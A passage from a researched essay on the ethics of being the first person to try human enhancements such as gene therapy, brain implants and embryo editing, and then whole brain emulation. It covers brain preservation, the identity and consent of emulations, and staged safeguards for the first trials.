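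The history of implants supports this pessimistic view. Harrell's device is far more useful than the one Matt Nagle received in 2004. Saver and Saver warn that users can lose a working implant when it becomes obsolete or the manufacturer stops supporting it. People who can't have a second implant or gene therapy may be stuck with the worst version.

Some advantages last. A student who learns faster for two years might win a place at a better university and benefit for decades. The rich could also stay ahead if prices never fell, or if they could afford every upgrade.

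Embryo edits are the hardest to upgrade. A child born in 2030 would keep the 2030 edits for life, while a sibling born ten years later might have better ones. Parents who edit early to give their child a competitive lead may therefore find that younger rivals have better edits.

### Freedom, fairness and precaution

Supporters of self-experimentation argue that adults own their bodies and may take risks with them. Some have acted on this belief. Elizabeth Parrish, who runs BioViva, began testing longevity gene therapies on herself in 2015 (*New Tech for Gene Therapy Could Advance Longevity*, proto.life, 2022). A scientist named Hanley tried a plasmid carrying a gene for a hormone that controls growth hormone, according to MIT Technology Review. Davis, in Entrepreneur, describes longevity as "having the freedom to live the way you want".

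This argument is strong when a well-informed adult takes a risk that falls only on them. Ageing eventually harms everyone, and a person who waits for perfect evidence may die first. But self-experimenters often say they are also helping others, and they can do that only if they publish what happens. Fight Aging!'s *A Shabby Pop-Sci Article on the Minicircle Trial of Follistatin Gene Therapy* defends the trial as responsible, low-cost research with educated volunteers. Its writer took part in the trial but signed a non-disclosure agreement, so he can't tell anyone the details.

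People who care about equal access worry that only the rich will be able to afford enhancement. The three gene and cell therapy societies warned that editing for a privileged few could eventually create a new branch of human evolution. Bootstrap Bio argued for editing on grounds of fairness, asking on its website why only the smart should have access to "smart genes".

Early access to an unproven therapy isn't much of a privilege. In ordinary drug trials, paid volunteers often take the first doses, and nearly half of the volunteers Fisher and colleagues interviewed had yearly household incomes below the price of one follistatin treatment. When rich people pay to go first, they take the risk themselves, and everyone else can learn from the results if the seller publishes them. Unequal access becomes a serious problem once a treatment works, so governments should spend their money making proven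 enhancements widely available.

Advocates of precaution point out that rules that seem like obstacles often exist because someone died. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at Sydney Law School, calls them "the direct inheritance of past tragedies", according to Progress Educational Trust. A disaster among healthy customers could also hurt patients. Williams, who works on eye disease, has this worry about cellular reprogramming, a possible anti-ageing treatment now in its first human trial. "If this goes catastrophically wrong, it might screw us all in the future," he told Scientific American (2026).

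Too much precaution also has drawbacks. Saver and Saver caution that singling out neural implants for special rules could discourage useful work, since other treatments carry many of the same risks. Regulators also face a timing problem called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to regulate, but nobody knows enough to regulate it well, and by the time its effects are clear it may be too widespread to control. Small early trials with published results are the best way to handle this problem, because regulators can learn about the effects before many people have bought the product.

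An adult should generally be free to try a temporary enhancement if the seller is honest about what is unknown. The case for precaution is much stronger when the change is permanent, and strongest when it affects both a child who never agreed to it and that child's descendants.

### Staging enhancement

Patients who could benefit should receive a new technology before healthy people do. Life Biosciences is doing this with cellular reprogramming. Its co-founder David Sinclair hopes to reverse ageing throughout the body, but the first trial treats eye disease, including glaucoma. Sinclair told National Geographic that the FDA likes enclosed spaces such as the eye for safety reasons. The participants might see better even if the treatment never slows ageing. Patients in such trials need a real chance of benefiting, because it would be unfair to use them merely to test a product for healthy customers.

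Healthy buyers can learn only some of what they need to know from results in patients. Testing an eye injection provides little evidence about the safety of treating the whole body, and an implant that helps a paralysed man type may not help anyone who can use a keyboard. The next step should therefore be a small trial in healthy people that includes a comparison group and measures an effect participants would notice.

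The table lists four enhancements, starting with the easiest to reverse. The periods are suggestions and would apply in addition to the usual safeguards for any new treatment, such as treating one person first and stopping after serious harm.

| Enhancement | Who should go first | What healthy people should wait for | Minimum follow-up | Cooling-off period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasmid injection | Patients with a disease that the protein might treat | Published results, including a comparison group | 5 years after the last dose | 1 month |
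| Brain implant | People with paralysis or speech loss | Proof that surgeons can safely remove or replace it after years of use | As long as it is in place, and 2 years after removal | 3 months |
| AAV gene therapy | Patients with a serious disease and no good alternative | Long-term results from patients at the same dose | 15 years | 3 months |
| Embryo editing | Couples who would pass a serious disease to every embryo | Evidence from edited children who have grown up | Into adulthood, if the person agrees | 6 months |

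Follow-up should last at least as long as a harm might take to appear. Christopher Gyngell, a bioethicist in Melbourne, warned that serious effects of a klotho therapy might not begin for about five years, according to Progress Educational Trust. One injection should wear off within a year, but a buyer who wants to stay young will probably need many. A yearly check costing $500 would add $2,500 over five years, a tenth of the price of Minicircle's follistatin treatment. The clinic should collect this money before the injection and give it to an independent registry, so the checks continue if the clinic closes.

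If embryo editing started with the couples who need it most, researchers would learn very slowly. If fewer than a dozen US births a year qualify, it would take more than 25 years to reach 300 children, roughly the number needed to show that the risk of a serious harm is below 1%. Researchers could find more couples elsewhere. Undark cites estimates of up to 200 couples in India who would certainly pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa with sickle cell disease. But then poorer families would take the early risks, and richer parents might use what researchers learned to enhance their own children. Enhancement by embryo editing should wait for decades, and may never be justified.

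The cooling-off period should begin after the buyer has received independent advice and before she travels. Someone who has flown to Roatán, paid for a hotel and told her friends will find it hard to change her mind. Any deposit should be refundable, and the seller shouldn't offer discounts for deciding quickly. Waiting a month does a healthy person almost no harm, although the same delay could kill a patient with heart failure.

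The FDA can't enforce these rules at a clinic in Honduras, but the United States could still require US-based companies, such as Minicircle, to register their overseas trials and publish the results before advertising to Americans. Until a government does so, buyers have to protect themselves. They can ask for the results from every earlier customer, including those who stopped replying, and find out who would pay for treatment if something went wrong. If the clinic wants a non-disclosure agreement, earlier customers may have signed one too, so their silence doesn't show that they are well.

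## What would going first mean for brain emulation?

Whole brain emulation would turn one person's brain into a computer model detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Nobody has done this for a human, so what going first would be like is conjecture, though experiments on flies, rats and pigs provide evidence about parts of the process. The first person would probably have to die before anyone could scan them, because the only methods that show enough detail destroy the brain. Unlike a pig heart recipient, an emulation that goes wrong may be unable to tell doctors how it feels. Even if the emulation goes well, it may be impossible to tell whether the original person survived.

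### From a brain to a computer model

Brain emulation would have five steps: preserving the brain, scanning it, reconstructing its wiring, simulating its activity, and giving the result a body or environment. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains how researchers do the first three in animals. They fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. The images show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Software traces each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome.

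A connectome doesn't fully show how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each neuron fires. Recordings from the same brain while it was alive could supply some of that information, but researchers rarely have both a connectome and recordings from one animal, and nobody can record every neuron in a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe working out function from structure as an unsolved challenge. Unless someone solves it, the first human emulation will rely partly on guesses about how the copied person's synapses and neurons behave.

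In a simple simulation, each model neuron adds up the signals it receives while its charge slowly leaks away. Say a neuron keeps 90% of its charge from one step to the next, receives 3 units at every step and fires when its charge reaches 10. Its charge rises from 3 to 5.7, then 8.1, then 10.3, so it fires on the fourth step. The computer repeats this calculation for every neuron and passes the signals along the connectome. A real brain also changes its connections as it learns, and a model that leaves this out can't form lasting memories.

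The model then needs senses and something to move, real or virtual. In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of how a fly's nervous system interacts with its body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that much of the control of the fly's behavior is local, which challenges the idea that the brain directs everything. An emulated brain without a realistic body may therefore behave abnormally.

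Zanichelli and colleagues use the word "emulation" only for a model that works internally the way the brain does. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate that person's style and opinions, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it was gone.

### What researchers have built so far

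In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off itself, and ate. Its main brain model, based on a map of a real female fly's brain, had 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Virtual dust activates touch neurons, the activity spreads through the model's connections, and neurons that trigger grooming in real flies start the grooming movement.

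The brain model selected among a few behaviours, but separate controllers moved the body. Eon's team or earlier researchers had trained these controllers to imitate real flies. Eon used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain, and its staff set by hand how strongly each would affect movement. The simulated fly's vision had little influence on its behaviour. The model largely lacked hormones, internal states such as hunger, and learning, so the fly couldn't form memories.

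Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) presents the virtual fly's behaviour as emerging from the wiring without training, but overlooks the trained controllers. A commenter on Song's *Less Dead* (2026), an essay about brain preservation, points out that the virtual body can walk without the brain model. The demonstration is useful evidence that a connectome can link some sensations to the right responses, but poor evidence that anyone has uploaded a fly.

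In September 2026, researchers published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). The nerve cord connects the brain to the body, so the map could help replace some of the links Eon chose by hand. Nexithon Technologies puts the proofreading at 44 person-years. At that rate per neuron, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 23 million person-years. Better software should reduce this greatly, but Januszewski and Jain still describe modelling a human brain as out of reach.

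Costs are falling too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstruction cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $1 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $86 billion.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. It identifies a shortage of experimental data as the main barrier. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Recent progress in AI could bring that date forward, especially by speeding up reconstruction, but the brain must be scanned before software can trace its neurons.

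Stanford University's "digital twin" of the human brain is a different kind of project. An AI model will learn to predict brain activity from two kinds of scan, one with millimetre resolution and one that tracks changes within milliseconds, according to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging over five years from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each.

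A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, so these scans can't reveal a person's wiring. The institute hopes combining them will produce a model with finer detail than the scans, but it hasn't yet shown this. The volunteers keep their brains, and the model won't be a copy of any volunteer.

### Preserving a brain for later

Someone who wants to be emulated can, at most, arrange for a company to preserve their brain in the hope that later generations will scan it. Traditional cryonics companies cool people after death and use chemicals called cryoprotectants to prevent ice from forming. These chemicals pull water out of the brain and shrink it. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes tissue from a man whose brain was short of oxygen for the two days before he died and went untreated for three hours afterward. The tissue was severely shrunken, though researchers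 could still identify synapses.

Nectome, a US company founded by Aurelia Song, first uses a preservative called glutaraldehyde to hold the cells in place. Song won two prizes for preserving a rabbit brain and a pig brain so well that the judges thought their connections could be traced. But she started the procedure while the animals were unconscious but still alive, which the law doesn't allow with people.

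In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Song reports that preservation has to begin within about 12 minutes of death. She preserved the brain of a 46-year-old man with ALS about 90 minutes after he died. It was the best-preserved whole human brain she had seen, but a neuroscientist who reviewed the images didn't think its connections could be traced. If this case is typical, preservation after an ordinary natural death will usually come too late for current methods to trace the brain's connections.

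Nectome therefore requires clients to be terminally ill and to arrange a medically assisted death. *Nectome*, an outsider's investigation of the company, notes that Oregon allows this only for people whom doctors expect to die within six months. In March 2026, the company quoted an initial price of $250,000. It had not yet preserved any clients and had no endowment for storing them.

The evidence for Nectome's method comes from a few animals. One commenter on *Less Dead* notes that its recent pig study used five animals and that preservation failed in the first two because of misplaced tubes. In another test, Andrew Critch, whose fund was considering supporting Nectome, watched the team preserve a rat after a five-minute delay. He chose brain slices at random, took them to an outside laboratory and, after consulting neuroscientists, judged the connections traceable. He recommended a $550,000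 investment, which Nectome later received.

Critch's check is better evidence than the company's word, but a rat brain is much smaller than a human one. Nectome argues in *Why do I believe preserving structure is enough?* that its method keeps more structure than a future emulation should need, including almost all the proteins in a synapse. That may be right, but intact structure is only a surrogate endpoint for a surviving memory, and nobody is known to have recovered a memory from a preserved mammal brain.

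### What could go wrong for the first person

A destructive scan leaves no brain to return to. If the scanner misses something important, nobody can scan the same tissue again.

A partly successful emulation might be worse than a complete failure. One with fixed connections, like Eon's fly, could not remember anything that happened after it started, so it might discover again and again that its body was gone.

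An emulation might also suffer without being able to report it. If the software that turns brain activity into speech failed, the emulation could be in pain while its operators saw only a silent program. Missing hormones or faulty sensory signals might cause distress unlike anything in a human brain, so the operators might not recognise the pattern. Running the emulation quickly would make this more dangerous, because at 1,000 times normal speed, eight unattended hours would feel to it like 11 months.

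A company or thief could also copy the emulation's file and run it to make it work unpaid, experiment on it or abuse it. A commenter on *Less Dead* asks whether even a 2% chance that a hostile government or AI would torture preserved people should make someone prefer death. An emulation would depend on its operator even more than retinal implant users depended on the company that abandoned them, because it couldn't think at all unless someone paid for the computers.

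In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the researcher Anders Sandberg proposes that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A virtual mouse would get the same protection as a real one, because mistreating a being that can feel is worse than being needlessly kind to one that can't. Researchers might also give emulations perfect painkillers by blocking the output of their pain systems, but Sandberg warns that this would work only if researchers understood suffering well enough to know what to block.

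### Would the emulation be the same person?

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) asks whether an emulation would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the person whose brain it copied.

Chalmers considers whether an emulation would be conscious by imagining that a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour would never change. If consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish when one tiny part was replaced or fade while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible, so he concludes that consciousness would probably remain throughout and that a perfect emulation would therefore be conscious.

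Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological can reply that the person would be wrong about their own experience. The argument also assumes perfect replacements, so it is limited reassurance about a first emulation with guessed connections and missing hormones.

Even if an upload were conscious, that wouldn't settle whether it was the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves the original unharmed, so that a biological Dave and a digital Dave exist side by side. Most people would say that the biological one is Dave and the digital one is a copy. If that is right, it is hard to see how destroying the biological Dave could turn the copy into him, so destructive uploading would kill Dave and leave a replica.

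One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. The digital Dave would then be Dave only if the biological one no longer existed. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to a different body, which many people find hard to accept.

The best argument that a patient would survive emulation starts with gradual replacement. If surgeons replaced 1% of the patient's brain every month for 100 months, no single month would seem to kill him, so he would apparently survive the whole process. Doing it faster shouldn't change whether he survives. Critics answer that small changes can add up, much as a man who loses one hair at a time eventually goes bald.

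Chalmers leans towards thinking people would survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he "would hesitate" before trying it. He considers gradual uploading safer. It would also be easier to do in stages, so a person who noticed something wrong after the first 1% could refuse the rest. But nobody can do it yet, and each replacement of part of the brain would carry surgical risk.

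### Agar's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that people can reject uploading without settling these questions, because it might fail and nobody can eliminate that risk, which makes choosing it irrational. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) traces the argument to Agar's book *Humanity's End*, where he called it "Searle's wager". Agar modelled it on Pascal's wager and named it after the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough for a computer to think. If Searle is right, someone who uploads destructively dies and leaves an unconscious machine behind. If he is wrong, they may gain a longer or better life, but Agar doesn't think this gain justifies the risk.

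The philosopher Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that people can't live by a rule against doing anything that might kill them, because too many actions carry that risk, including driving to dinner.

Levy's objection works against an absolute rule, but the sizes of the risk and the gain still matter. A healthy woman might have 40 good years left and stand to get 100 as an emulation if she survived the process. Uploading would increase her expected good years only if her chance of surviving were above 40%, and nobody could honestly promise her that. If she had only a month to live, the threshold would be about 1 in 1,200. Agar's argument is therefore much stronger for healthy people than for dying ones.

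The calculation leaves out results worse than death. A LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* raises the possibility that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. If a century of suffering is as bad as a century of happiness is good, a dying person gains on average only if the happy century is more likely. Nobody knows either probability. Imagining a longer happy life or longer torture can also change the answer, so neither possibility should decide the matter on its own.

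### Scan now, preserve or wait?

Scanning a living person's brain now would kill them without producing an emulation. Even for someone who has just died, storing the brain is better than scanning it straight away, as long as the storage is reliable. A future scanner might recover details that current scanners miss.

Healthy people should wait. They may die suddenly, when planned preservation is impossible, but that small risk can't justify giving up decades of life.

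A terminally ill person can use preservation to keep waiting for emulation after death. The odds are probably low, because several things have to go right. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance of each of the following: the brain keeps enough information, storage lasts, emulation becomes possible, someone chooses to run this brain, and the emulation works well. The combined chance is about 3%. If there is also a 50% chance that the emulation would be the same person, the chance of survival falls to about 1.6%. One commenter on *Less Dead* who has signed up for traditional cryopreservation puts its chance of working at 5%. For storage, a 1% risk of failure each year leaves a 61% chance of lasting 50 years.

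Someone who had already chosen an assisted death would give up only money for this chance, though $250,000 could help their family a lot. Someone who gave up three good months for a 1.6% chance of successful emulation would need it to provide 16 extra good years to break even. Some patients outlive a six-month prognosis by years, so they could give up much more time.

Preservation after a natural death doesn't shorten the person's life, but the brain will probably be in much worse condition. One researcher who replied to *Less Dead* thinks future methods could use molecular differences between cells to reconnect neurons that look untraceable today. This hope is reasonable, but he doesn't demonstrate the idea in a whole human brain.

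A preserved person can't wait for more evidence and then decide, because someone else will decide whether to run the emulation, perhaps in a world the person would have hated. To keep some control, they can appoint trustees and write down what evidence they would want before being emulated and in what circumstances they would rather stay dead.

### Who can consent?

A person can consent to being preserved and scanned, and to an attempt to start an emulation of them. The emulation can't consent before it runs. The person can't decide everything that happens afterwards, because the emulation will know what being an emulation is like, and the person didn't know that when they consented.

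An emulation has the right to stop the experiment whether it is the same person as the original or a new one. If it is the same person, it can withdraw like any other trial participant. If it is a new person, the original never had the authority to bind it. The original is then more like a parent deciding for a young child, and shouldn't volunteer the emulation purely to help science. The first run should therefore offer the emulation a realistic prospect of a decent life.

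If an emulation asks to stop, operators should pause it immediately and save its state. Deletion needs more safeguards, because a fault might cause despair that a repair could relieve. The emulation should have to ask for deletion on several occasions, after staff have tried to fix the problem, but nobody should make it keep running in agony between requests.

A paused emulation can't agree to start again. Before each run, it should record what would have to change before anyone restarts it. If it never had the chance, an advocate with no stake in the company should decide whether to restart it.

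If operators start two copies, one can't consent for the other, although both remember the same life up to that point. The original's consent should therefore cover only one running emulation. That emulation might later agree to be copied, but the copy would need the same right to stop.

### Testing the proposed safeguards

Animal emulations should come first, and researchers need a harder test than whether a virtual fly can walk. They could train ten flies to avoid one of two smells, chosen at random for each fly, and then preserve, scan and emulate their brains. A second team, which didn't know what each fly had learned, would test which smell each emulation avoided. Guessing would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts, so a perfect score would be good evidence that individual memories had survived.

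Researchers would then have to repeat this in mammals. Even if they successfully emulated a mouse, they couldn't tell whether the emulation felt like the same mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations. Eon Systems is drafting a framework, but other groups should decide what counts as a pass, because Eon has an interest in passing.

Starting with volunteers who died naturally would ensure that nobody died sooner for the sake of the project. But their brains would probably be damaged, and emulating a damaged brain is likely to produce a confused or suffering emulation. Researchers should use such brains to test scanners and tracing software, but should not run the resulting emulations. The first emulation should come from someone who was terminally ill, had chosen an assisted death for other reasons, and had doctors independent of the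 preservation company. Even then, it may be hard to tell how much the hope of emulation influenced the choice.

The first run should be short, no faster than normal speed, and limited to one emulation. Starting a hundred copies together would repeat the mistake of the London TGN1412 trial. The system should pause automatically if it detects seizure-like activity, strong activity in circuits linked to pain or panic, or a loss of communication. A one-minute run limits how long the emulation can suffer, but it may not reveal a failure to form lasting memories. Later runs should continue from the saved state, because restarting from the original scan would erase whatever the emulation had experienced.

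A legal ban on unauthorised copies would give the emulation grounds to sue, but it couldn't recover a stolen file. Operators should encrypt the scan and divide the key among several trustees, so that no single person can start a copy. The ban should allow an inactive backup, because without one a hardware fault could destroy the emulation.

Money held in trust would protect the emulation if its operator failed. If running it cost $50,000 a year and the fund earned 2% after inflation, the trust would need $2.5 million to pay for it indefinitely. Nectome plans to set aside 100 times the yearly storage cost for each client, but storing a body is probably far cheaper than running a brain. If the trust ran short of money, the trustees should pause the emulation and keep the file.

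### Why behaviour may not settle survival

A successful emulation would remember the original's life and would probably insist that it was the same person, even if the original had died and it was a replica. The family might believe it, but they might also believe an AI trained on the original's old messages.

A person could make the test harder by writing 20 questions about private memories before death and sealing the answers. With four choices per question, the chance of guessing at least 15 correctly is less than 1 in 100,000. A good score would show that the model had recovered memories from the brain, provided nobody had leaked the answers. It wouldn't show that the emulation was conscious. It also wouldn't show that the original had survived, since the digital Dave could pass the same test while the biological Dave was still alive.

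Given this uncertainty, operators should treat the emulation as though it can suffer, as Sandberg proposes, and people deciding whether to die to be scanned should allow for the possibility that they won't be the one who wakes up. A company shouldn't sell emulation as survival just because its first customer's emulation says it survived.

The table suggests what evidence should open each gate.

| Gate | Evidence required | What may happen next | Reason to pause |
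|---|---|---|---|
| Insects and small fish | Emulations keep individual memories and predict responses that researchers didn't use to build them | Work on mammals | Other laboratories can't repeat the results |
| Mammals | The same results, plus new learning and normal responses to simulated painkillers | Scans of donated human brains, without running them | Lasting signs of pain or panic |
| Human scans | Traceable wiring throughout the brain, and tests of how much each remaining guess matters | Preparation for one human run | Large gaps or damaged regions |
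| First human run | The original's written consent, a tested way to communicate, an independent advocate, locked files and a full trust fund | One minute, with one emulation | Distress, seizure-like activity, lost communication or a request to stop |
| Longer runs | The emulation understands its situation, forms memories and agrees to continue | Hours, then days, then months | The same problems, or a gradual decline |
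| More terminally ill volunteers | At least a year of stable life for the first emulation, and its honest account of what that life is like | A few people, one at a time | Any serious failure that researchers can't explain |
| Healthy volunteers | A method that leaves the original unharmed, or much better reasons to believe that people survive uploading | Small trials with the same safeguards | Harm to the original, or to the emulation |
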